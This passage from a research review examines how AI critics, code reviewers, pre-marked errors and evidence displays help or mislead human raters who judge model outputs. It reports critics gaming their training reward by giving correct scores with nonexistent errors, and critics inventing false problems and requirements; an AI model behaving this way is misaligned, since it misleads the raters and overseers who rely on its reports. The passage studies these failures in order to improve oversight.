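The procedure makes the critic open a quotation from the answer, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic open another quotation in each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The winner is the one with the highest value of:

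reward score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

Suppose three of the candidates for the Apollo 11 answer have the following reward scores. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.3 | Total, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the sentence about Collins is false | 1 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.3 | 2.5 |
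| B: the same, plus the padding and Aldrin's absence | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | **2.5** | 3.1 |
| C: the same as B, plus a wrong "correction" of the date and a quibble about wording | 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 | **3.2** |

B has two more highlights than A and a reward score 0.4 lower, so B ranks above A once the modifier exceeds 0.2 per highlight. C adds another two highlights and lowers the reward score by another 0.9, so it ranks first once the modifier exceeds 0.45. A developer who wants critiques that catch everything will choose a high modifier and accept more comments like the false one about the date. In the actual experiments, the four settings averaged two, three, four and five highlights, and the standard version of CriticGPT uses the setting that averages four.

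With reinforcement learning alone, the critic's claims were more often right than ChatGPT's, but on natural bugs it left out more of the serious problems. The search made its critiques more complete again. Applying the same search and reward model to ordinary ChatGPT also helped, but could not bring its rate of false problems and nitpicks as low as the critic's. Even with the search, the critic's rate was still quite high.

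Nobody knows which setting is best for training. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would collect a separate set of ratings at each setting and train a model on each, but they considered this too expensive. They could judge the settings only by the quality of the critiques.

One could instead put a price on each comment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer for programmers, which aims to make comments that maximise:

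P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes, and one with a 10% chance is worth 6 − 5 − 9 = −8. The break-even point is about 21%. If the fault is so minor that fixing it saves only 5 minutes, a comment breaks even only if it is certain to be right. These figures are invented too, but they show why a reviewer might leave out true comments on style. For a rater, the saving would be a more accurate rating, which is much harder to value than a programmer's time.

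Better models can report fewer false problems without missing more real ones. In Mahmud's experiment, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking both missed 2.6% of the buggy modules, but GPT-4.1 mini rejected 53.5% of the correct ones and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 1.8%. Across all 12 models, false rejections outnumbered missed bugs by 325 to 59. Some false rejections came from misreading the rules of the programming language, and others from made-up requirements. These results suggest that reporting false problems can be a critic's bigger weakness, at least for short code with a clear specification.

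### Training critics on whether an answer improves

Human ratings of critiques are expensive, and many newer critic models are trained without them. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic comments on a program, another model revises it, and software runs the revised version. The critic earns a reward if the revised program works, so no person has to rate the critique.

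A critique can earn this reward and still be useless to a rater. If the revising model can already name who walked on the Moon, "check the crew" may be enough for it to correct the sentence about Collins, but a rater needs to be told what is wrong. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) addresses a version of this problem by keeping a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful, because the model may fix an answer after reading a vague comment that didn't help.

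Rewarding a critic based on revised answers can also fail to teach it to judge whether the original answer is wrong. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics trained this way gave more helpful feedback but did not get much better at telling good answers from bad ones, and that training sometimes collapsed. It therefore trains critics in two stages to improve both abilities. Raters need a critic with both, since a helpful-sounding correction to a right answer points to a problem that doesn't exist.

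Human comments are still used in training, but often for a different purpose. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, for instance, used the written comments in HelpSteer3 to train a feedback model whose output goes to an editing model rather than to a rater.

### Checking that the reported problem exists

A critic can also learn to give the right verdict for the wrong reason if training rewards every critique whose verdict on the answer is correct. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark for judging critiques by the same standard.

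In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Experts at DeepSeek scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model earned a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs. They ran into a problem because this reward did not depend on whether the model's criticisms were correct. If a proof deserved 0.5 because it skipped a step, a model that gave it 0.5 but reported a nonexistent error in another line would still earn the full reward of 1.

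The solution was a second model, called a meta-verifier, trained on experts' ratings of the first model's analyses. It checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The first model's reward for an accurate score is now multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis, so an accurate score with an analysis rated 0 gets a reward of 0. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the first model had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so a fresh set of expert ratings would be better evidence of improvement.

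The meta-verifier serves much the same purpose as Saunders and colleagues' helpfulness task, but has a larger role in training. To speed up annotation, Shao and colleagues also showed their annotators problems from several analyses of each proof. They concluded from this that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, and that they could automate more of the process. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced the annotators with an automatic version of the process and reported that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

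Two other projects compare a critic's claims with what people wrote. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) rewards a proof checker for finding the errors that experts marked and penalises it for reporting false ones. It doesn't count complaints about anything after the first fatal error as false, since the proof has already failed. *EnGRICH* (2026) splits a model's critique into single claims before matching them with other claims. The instructions require keeping vague praise, unsupported assertions and repetitions, so that splitting doesn't make the critique look better than it was.

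### Reviewers built for people

The main difference between CriticGPT and the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe is that the newer reviewer can search the whole code base and run programs, while CriticGPT read one question and one short piece of code. With these tools, the reviewer can check a suspected problem before commenting on it. The tools let a GPT-5 model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

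It also puts precision ahead of finding every bug, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses in training, where no person reads the false alarms and a missed error may be rewarded. Critiques for paid raters fall between the two, because a person has to check each comment but the resulting rating goes into training, where missed errors matter more. A critic tuned for either purpose may therefore not suit raters.

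The order in which a critic gives its reasoning and verdict also affects its accuracy. When Mahmud had three of the weaker reviewers explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, without changing anything else, their accuracy rose by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling them to trace the logic step by step didn't help if they still had to give the verdict first. In one case, a model called a circuit correct and then explained why it was buggy. Sampling five answers and taking a majority vote didn't help either, because the reviewers mostly made the same mistake every time.

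Giving a critic more time to reason seems to help mainly by reducing the number of false problems it reports. When Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation their reviewer could use, it found many known bugs even with a small budget, and a larger budget mainly reduced false alarms. They tested it on problems that people had already confirmed, so the experiment couldn't show whether any new problems it reported were real.

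## What critiques and pre-marked errors do to error detection

Raters who read a critic's critiques can catch more errors than raters who work alone, but this depends on the task and on whether the critic is better than the rater at finding errors.

### Eight critiques beside a summary

Saunders and colleagues tested their 2022 critic on summaries of fairly long passages (about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens), where they expected help to make the most difference. For each question, their best model wrote one summary and a contractor wrote two, one honest and one with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters checked each kind of summary with and without critiques, which made six conditions. A different person took each condition, so nobody saw the same passage twice.

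The raters had to list every flaw they could find and rate the summary from 1 to 7, with no time limit. Those in the aided conditions also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each one was. They could click on a critique to copy it into their own list and edit the wording, but they edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied.

Aided raters listed about 50% more flaws than unaided raters. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without aid, and the mean rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor and concerned missing information, but raters also listed more serious flaws and more inaccuracies.

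The critiques cost raters almost no time. An earlier trial compared different numbers of them:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws listed per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

Showing raters quotations that supported each critique saved them a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time. These differences in time are small enough to be due to chance.

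### Why the experiment needed planted flaws

Longer lists and lower ratings don't prove that the aided raters judged better, because a critic that misled raters could produce the same figures as one that helped them. Suppose a critic tells a rater that Apollo 11 landed on 21 July, contrary to the answer, and that the answer should have named the launch site. A rater who accepts both comments will list two more flaws and lower the rating, although the first comment is false and the second is a quibble.

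The deliberately misleading summaries avoided this problem. Contractors had tried to hide flaws in them that were serious but slow to spot, and had written down what those flaws were. Afterwards, they checked whether each rater had found the hidden flaw and whether the rater's other complaints were valid.

Raters found the hidden flaws 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

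Precision hardly changed. The contractors judged 71% of the aided raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unaided raters, so the aid does not seem to have made raters much less careful about what they accepted.

The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Together with the percentages, this implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. If a developer trains a reward model on each listed flaw separately, the training data will contain more real flaws and more false ones, in about the same proportion as before.

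The critic was trained on critiques written by the same pool of contractors. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make the contractors more careful at their own task. Raters from elsewhere, with different ideas about what counts as a flaw, might have copied fewer of its comments.

### CriticGPT and experienced contractors

McAleese and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, using real coding questions and professional code raters. The raters were contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT's training data, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. A typical review took about fifty minutes.

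In the aided condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in as a draft review. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, but less often edited them or added new ones. Other contractors, who had a description of the known bug, then rated the finished reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

Contractors aided by CriticGPT wrote much more complete reviews than unaided contractors did, but their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own critiques. The aided reviews contained fewer false problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than the unaided reviews. The aided contractors improved CriticGPT's drafts mainly by deleting bad comments, and seldom by finding bugs it had missed.

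Deleting comments is still useful, because a critic set to report fewer false problems also misses more real bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT alone did not match the aided contractors' critiques at any tested setting, because none gave equally complete critiques with as few false problems. This is the study's best evidence that the contractors still added something.

Raters also compared whole critiques of naturally occurring bugs:

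| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The abstract of the CriticGPT paper gives a figure of 63% for CriticGPT against human critiques, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the post that announced the work, gives 63% for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. Both are correct, because the two results happen to round to the same number. The first two rows of the table are more informative, because they show that the critic with a person did no better against unaided contractors than the critic alone. The small difference between them is within the margin of error.

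McAleese and colleagues looked at why unaided contractors missed so many bugs. The most important reason was that they made fewer comments, followed by unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and then the difficulty of the bugs. If short reviews were the main cause, asking contractors for more comments or paying them to write longer reviews might provide some of the benefit without a critic. The study didn't test this.

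### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

In the CriticGPT study, contractors marked down 24% of supposedly flawless answers when they had a critique and 6% when they did not. The answers came from ChatGPT's training data, and most were not about code.

The 24% and 6% figures come from different kinds of samples, so they don't show that critiques made raters four times as likely to notice a missed error. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and if the critic is any good, those contain more errors than average. The 6% comes from answers that no critic had selected.

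An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 supposedly flawless answers contain a serious error, and that second raters working alone catch 60 of these errors. They mark down 6% of all answers. Now suppose the critic reports a problem in 300 answers, including 80 of the 100 bad ones:

| Who re-checks which answers | Errors caught | Share marked down |
|---|---|---|
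| Unaided raters, all 1,000 answers | 60 | 6% |
| Unaided raters, the 300 that the critic selected | 48 | 16% |
| Aided raters, the 300 that the critic selected | 72 | 24% |

In this example, critiques raise the share of answers marked down from 16% to 24%, and the rest of the apparent gain comes from choosing which answers to re-check. To measure the effect of reading critiques, the researchers would have needed unaided raters to re-check the same answers.

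There is also no independent check that the lower ratings were right. Some of the 24% may come from raters who believed there was a problem when there wasn't, and OpenAI acknowledges that this sometimes happens.

The result does support using a critic to choose which answers to re-check. McAleese and colleagues found that when they prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, they were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer false problems. A developer who can re-check only some of its training data could use this method even if reading the critiques didn't help raters.

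### Choosing between two answers

In the experiments so far, participants mainly listed flaws or wrote reviews. Raters who produce RLHF data more often choose between two answers, and the evidence for that task is much weaker.

Saunders and colleagues first used comparisons. They took the pooled judgment of five unaided raters as the reference label and tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's produced a small one that could have been chance, although raters worked faster. The researchers dropped this design because they would have needed far more ratings to detect an effect.

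McAleese and colleagues ran another test on difficult programming problems. They showed contractors one solution that passed all the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled from ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to problems that were hard enough, but the critic had only one attempt at each solution and could not spot the bugs. The critic was also an early version that did not use the search procedure.

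Despite both failures, critiques may still help raters compare answers. The 2022 result with human critiques suggests that good enough critiques can, and today's critics are much stronger than those in either failed case. But helping raters list more flaws does not guarantee better preference data, because a rater can list more flaws in both answers and still choose the same one as before.

### When the critic is no better than the reviewer

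CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than the contractors did, so it had a lot of room to help them. The AI and the human reviewers were more evenly matched in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed short programs in Java or Python. The programs contained 48 planted issues in total, ranging from duplicated code and inaccurate documentation to logic bugs.

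The analysis covers 72 reviews, split equally between three conditions. The developers worked alone in the first and started from a review by GPT-4 in the second. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue, which they believed a model had written. This condition simulates a future tool that misses nothing important.

| Starting point | Planted issues in the final review (median) | All issues reported (average) |
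|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 |
| Review naming every planted issue | 100% | 9.6 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who were given those reviews found barely any others. If they had kept all of GPT-4's finds and caught half of the remaining issues, the rate they achieved when working alone, the final reviews would have contained about 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50). They seem to have concentrated on the lines that GPT-4's comments pointed to. Unaided developers who reviewed the same program commented on a wider variety of lines.

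The longer reviews were not much more useful either. Developers kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 issues that GPT-4 reported, but many of these were minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers gave the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional issues 1.6. In one of the additional issues, GPT-4 praised a method's logic and suggested that it "might benefit from comments". It also missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

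The help didn't save time either. Even developers with the complete review took about as long as those working alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They were also no more confident in their reviews.

With so few reviews, the result is less certain than the two medians suggest. Tufano and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but their standard error is large enough that the true effect could be anywhere from halving the odds to doubling them. The study can rule out an improvement as large as the one from the complete review, but not a modest one.

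In both code studies, aided reviewers found about as much as the reviewer or the AI, whichever was better, would have found alone. The AI was better in the CriticGPT study, while the developer was slightly better in the GPT-4 study. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a stronger critic would probably raise the aided score, as the complete review did. But people will still miss what the critic misses unless they also keep searching for themselves.

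There is evidence that human reviewers and AI notice mostly different problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared what human reviewers and ChatGPT suggested for 179 real code changes. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human suggestions. It also raised many issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, and about 40% of these were meaningful. With so little overlap, a full list from each should cover much more than either one alone, though somebody would have to discard the other 60% of ChatGPT's additions.

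Tufano and colleagues therefore suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their own. Developers may not like this order. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers tried one tool that presented its review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference is weak evidence of which order catches more bugs.

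### Automated review in daily use

Companies now use automated reviewers on a large scale, mostly to check pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Deployments provide far more data than experiments do, but they mainly measure whether programmers act on comments:

- In the company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of the automated comments as resolved.
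- At OpenAI, according to Trębacz and colleagues, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the newer reviewer's comments. By October 2025, the reviewer was also checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

These figures are closer to a measure of precision than of detection. They show that programmers consider many of the comments worth acting on, but not how many bugs the reviewer and the programmer both missed. They are also only a rough measure of precision, because a programmer may make a harmless change just to resolve a comment, or may decide that a correctly identified problem isn't worth fixing.

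Reviews can also take longer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and the average pull request took longer to close. The extra time may be worthwhile if reviews catch more bugs, but the summary gives no figure for bugs caught.

OpenAI has some indirect evidence that its automated code reviewer catches errors people used to miss. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need a bug fix later. But they had no comparison group without the reviewer, and the tools that write the code were improving over the same period. They also warn that teams may come to treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

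None of this shows that paid raters now routinely work with critiques. In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into its rating process. In December 2025, Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, and colleagues wrote that the earlier research was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They were discussing review for programmers, so the remark doesn't show what happened to the plan for raters.

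### Translations with the errors already marked

Raters have to read a critique and turn it into a rating. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* describes a more direct aid, which highlights errors in the text before the rater opens it. The errors come from GEMBA, a system that prompts GPT-4 to list the errors in a translation. The rater corrects the highlighted spans and then gives a score from 0 to 100, as in the ESA protocol. GEMBA tends to mark too much, which the researchers wanted because raters can delete a wrong mark faster than they can search a text for a missing one.

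They hired 21 professional translators to rate English-to-German translations and compared the results with ordinary ESA:

| | Without marks | With GEMBA's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Correlation between a rater's scores two months apart | 0.222 | 0.486 |

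The researchers emphasise that time per error span fell by more than half, from 71 seconds to 31. But GEMBA had supplied most of those spans, so this doesn't measure how fast people find errors. The 71-second figure is also hard to reconcile with the other figures, since 58 seconds and 0.45 spans per segment would give about 129 seconds per span. Time per segment, which fell by about 10%, is a safer guide.

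The higher correlations are also ambiguous. Calculating scores from the spans raised agreement between raters from 0.327 to 0.671, but the researchers acknowledge that this happened because both raters started from the same marks. They give more weight to the scores in the table, which the raters assigned themselves, but shared marks can also make those scores more similar, whether or not the marks are right. The comparison with a separate set of expert MQM ratings is better evidence. Aided raters' scores for individual segments matched those ratings more closely than ordinary ESA scores did, while the two methods' overall rankings of translation systems matched the expert ranking about equally well.

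### Did the raters accept the marks blindly?

To look for blind acceptance, the researchers first checked whether raters made fewer corrections as they went along. The number stayed the same, which suggests that raters didn't come to trust GEMBA more with experience, but they might have trusted it too much from the start.

They then repeated the test with random words from the original ESA study. Part of a translation was nonsense, and GEMBA's marks deliberately left it out. Each rater also saw the undamaged version:

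| Raters' response to the damaged version | Without marks | With GEMBA's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the nonsense | 56% | 71% |
| Marked more errors than in the undamaged version | 54% | 61% |
| Gave a lower score than to the undamaged version | 86% | 76% |

Aided raters were more likely to mark the nonsense but less likely to lower the score for it. The researchers average the three rows, get 69% with marks and 65% without, and conclude that raters paid attention. The last row matters because people use the score to rank translation systems. Damaged versions averaged 52.6 with or without GEMBA's marks. Undamaged versions scored lower when GEMBA had marked errors in them (75.8 against 79.5), which narrowed the gap between the two. The marks therefore lowered raters' opinion of the normal text but didn't make them more lenient toward the nonsense.

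Raters also accepted a smaller share of GEMBA's marks after it failed. The share fell from 84% in the document just before a damaged one to 73% in the document just after.

All of these damaged passages test what happens when the model overlooks an error. They don't test whether raters will reject a mark on text that is fine. When GEMBA marked nothing in a segment, raters added nothing in nearly 90% of cases, and the researchers take this as confirmation that GEMBA misses few errors. But raters who trusted it blindly would have produced the same result. This matters because the researchers propose skipping such segments, which would save up to 24% of the budget. In their data, skipping them changed only one of the comparisons between systems.

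One result hints that the marks could favour particular systems. GEMBA runs on GPT-4, and both GEMBA and the raters who used its marks ranked GPT-4's translations first. The researchers suggest taking the marks from two different models to reduce this bias.

### False marks among the real ones

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, a 2025 study by Google researchers, professional translators corrected error marks without knowing whether the marks came from themselves, another translator or an automatic system. The researchers added false marks to one document per language pair. They randomly chose one or two tokens that none of three earlier raters had marked, labelled them as a major error, and mixed them with the real marks from the rater who had found the most errors.

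| What raters did with the false marks | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed them | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept them as they were | 12.8% | 24.8% |

The researchers had expected raters to keep almost none of the false marks. A few raters account for many of those kept, including one who kept 78.8%. The median rater kept 8.8% in one language pair and 13.5% in the other. A developer could therefore plant some false marks in ordinary work to identify raters who approve whatever they see. The false marks were mixed with real marks made by a person, so the test measures trust in existing marks in general. Raters might be more suspicious of marks they know are automatic.

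Pre-marking still improved the ratings overall. When raters started from automatic marks, they deleted 25 to 29% of them and added about twice as many new ones as the system had supplied. In nearly every comparison, their final marks agreed better with marks that people had checked twice than ordinary first-pass marks did. The work also took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. However, the raters were experienced and both automatic systems were reasonably good. The researchers caution that the benefit might not be the same with less experienced raters or a worse system.

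A second look helped raters find more errors even without a model. When they reviewed their own work, they marked additional errors equal to 30% of the original number in one language pair and 41% in the other. Developers considering an aid that slows raters down should compare it with simply asking raters to take a second look.

The interface can also affect how many false marks survive. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking data that an AI system had filled in, participants corrected fewer entries and left more errors in place when they had to supply the right value for each entry they rejected. Raters should therefore be able to delete a false mark without explaining or replacing it.

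## Finding and showing evidence for factual claims

A rater who reads a critique still has to check whether the error it describes is real. For a factual claim, this usually means searching the web and reading several pages. An evidence aid does the searching. It can then leave the judgment to the rater, or explain the evidence and give its own verdict.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The aid that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind checks one sentence at a time. It is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that learned from fact-checks written by people. They print a sample of its output for a sentence which says, in effect, that strawberries provide a significant part of the vitamin C a person needs each day. The aid goes through five steps:

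1. It splits the sentence into claims. Here there are two: strawberries contain vitamin C, and the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily intake.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. Each query returns about five results with a short extract from each page.
3. It selects quotations. In this case it chose three: a scientific article that puts the vitamin C in fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, a health page that says adults need 40 mg a day, and a US government database that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g. A program checks that every quotation matches the search extract word for word.
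4. It reasons about each claim. Since 100 g of strawberries supplies 58.8 mg and an adult needs 40 mg, the second claim holds.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and then on the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

Splitting a sentence into claims shows which part is wrong, but a claim often depends on the text around it. A rater can't search for evidence on "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", a sentence in the style of the test set, without knowing that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen. Raters therefore saw the whole answer as well as the sentence.

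A rater who read only the last two steps of the strawberry sample, and not the quotations, would miss that the sources disagree. At the bottom of the article's range, 100 g of strawberries would supply an eighth of an adult's daily need, and the database's figure is above that whole range. The aid's reasoning relies on the database and doesn't mention the conflict. Its verdict may still be right, but it depends on which figure one trusts.

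### Answers that carry their own sources

In earlier systems, the model that wrote the answer also supplied the evidence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web with text commands, copy extracts as references, and write an answer based on them. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its own references. They judged whether each claim was supported, without doing any research themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge.

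When an answer comes with extracts from its sources, raters can check whether an extract supports a technical claim mostly by reading carefully, whereas deciding whether the claim is true may take expertise. Nakano and colleagues argue that raters will therefore judge more accurately and agree more often. That is plausible, but they didn't have raters judge the same answers without references, so the study doesn't measure the benefit. Raters agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, counting a neutral rating as half an agreement with a preference for either side. Each comparison took about ten minutes, and most of the raters had a university degree.

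Using several of the aids already described, raters scored the trustworthiness of the references, marked each claim with its level of support, and compared the answers on several aspects before making an overall choice. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the overall choice in 90% of tasks. Training used only that choice. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other labels, but this did not make it significantly better at predicting which answer raters preferred. The detailed labels may still have made raters more careful.

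*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs each answer with a single quotation. The software lets the model quote only text that appears in the source, so it can't invent a quotation. Raters judge whether the answer is a plausible reply and whether the quotation is enough to convince them that the whole answer is true. Both questions are necessary because a quotation can support a reply that doesn't explain anything. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the model replied that they are the only fruit that do, and the quotation supported this. On selected test questions, 80% of short factual answers and 67% of longer explanations met both criteria.

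Later the same year, Glaese and colleagues used the method in conversation. Their chatbot Sparrow showed raters an extract from its search results beside a factual reply, and the evidence supported the reply 78% of the time. They also report that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to answer even the easier question of whether a statement was faithful to its evidence.

### When a supported claim is false

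GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, show that an answer can be supported without being true. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported. In a separate task, assessors saw the answers without the quotations but with the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and they judged only 22.4% truthful.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters had instructions to reject any answer they knew to be false, and their comments suggest they noticed the problem. They accepted the answers anyway because the quotations in a sense supported them.

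Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a model to quote evidence makes some true answers hard to give. Probably no web page states that Red Bull can't make wings grow, so the model has nothing to quote for the correct answer. The model can use a correction if someone has published one. For example, it correctly said that people use all of their brain because it found an article debunking the myth that they use only 10%.

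Training GopherCite to give supported answers did not make it more truthful on these questions than its base model, Gopher, which was truthful 31.0% of the time. GopherCite was informative more often (96.9% against 82.2%), and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative was about the same for both models (22.2% and 21.2%). All these systems used models that are now long outdated, but a better model would face the same difficulty with claims that nobody has denied in print.

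### Nine displays of the same search

Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker separate from the model that wrote the answers. Its output always has the same structure, so they could show raters some parts and hide others to find out which parts helped.

The researchers focused on the sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each of the 1,918 sentences, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict of the rest, about 33 on average. Confidence was the share of those outputs that agreed with the majority. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence. Confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, and the verdict was right on only 60.5% of them. Unaided raters did better, so the experiment tested whether people can benefit from an assistant that is less accurate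 than they are.

Ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people each, took part. One worked without the aid but could search the web. The others saw one of nine displays:

- the search results alone
- the search results with the selected quotations
- one of six combinations of the reasoning, verdicts and confidence
- a "debate", in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate

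Warnings told every aided group that the information might be misleading.

The table shows the individual accuracy of three of the groups on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results with quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

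The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. The unaided total is also uncertain, because the paper gives 67.3% in one place and 69.3% in another. The 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. If 69.3% is correct, the quotations added four percentage points, not six.

Quotations helped raters when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right, but it also caused clear over-reliance. On sentences where the verdict was wrong, raters' accuracy fell from about 60% to below 50%. Showing the overall verdict with a confidence score, without the reasoning, also caused significant over-reliance. A verdict alone lowered accuracy on these sentences too, but the drop could be due to chance.

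The result for quotations does not prove that raters can resist misleading evidence. Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the aid's final verdict was right, but a wrong verdict can follow from good quotations. If the aid finds the right page and then misreads it, a rater who sees only the page may well reach the correct conclusion. To test whether raters can resist misleading evidence, a study would need to check the quotations themselves or plant misleading ones.

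Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, with an accuracy of 68.7%. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them. But raters with this display took the longest per sentence, which suggests that many did read the results and got little from them. If so, much of the value lies in choosing the right two or three passages. This is only a likely explanation, though, because the gap between the displays with and without selected quotations was not statistically significant. The debate display had the lowest overall accuracy, at 64.9%. It avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the model was right. It contained twice as much text as any other display, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

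The overall benefit of quotations also needs confirmation. Its p-value of 0.023 is below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test, but the researchers compared nine displays with the same unaided group, and a strict correction for nine tests would lower the threshold to about 0.006. In a follow-up that doubled raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgments were correct, raters with quotations scored 72.4% and those without scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. All nine displays also made raters slower.

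Compared with showing quotations alone, adding the model's reasoning and verdicts gained about 7 points when the model was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, the fuller display would do better than quotations alone only when the model was right more than about 74% of the time. That is well above the model's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences but below its 87.7% on the whole set. Some of the fuller displays did do better than quotations on sentences where the model was more confident. But the model is usually more accurate than the raters on those sentences, so a developer could just use its verdicts.

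### Passages, explanations and arguments for both sides

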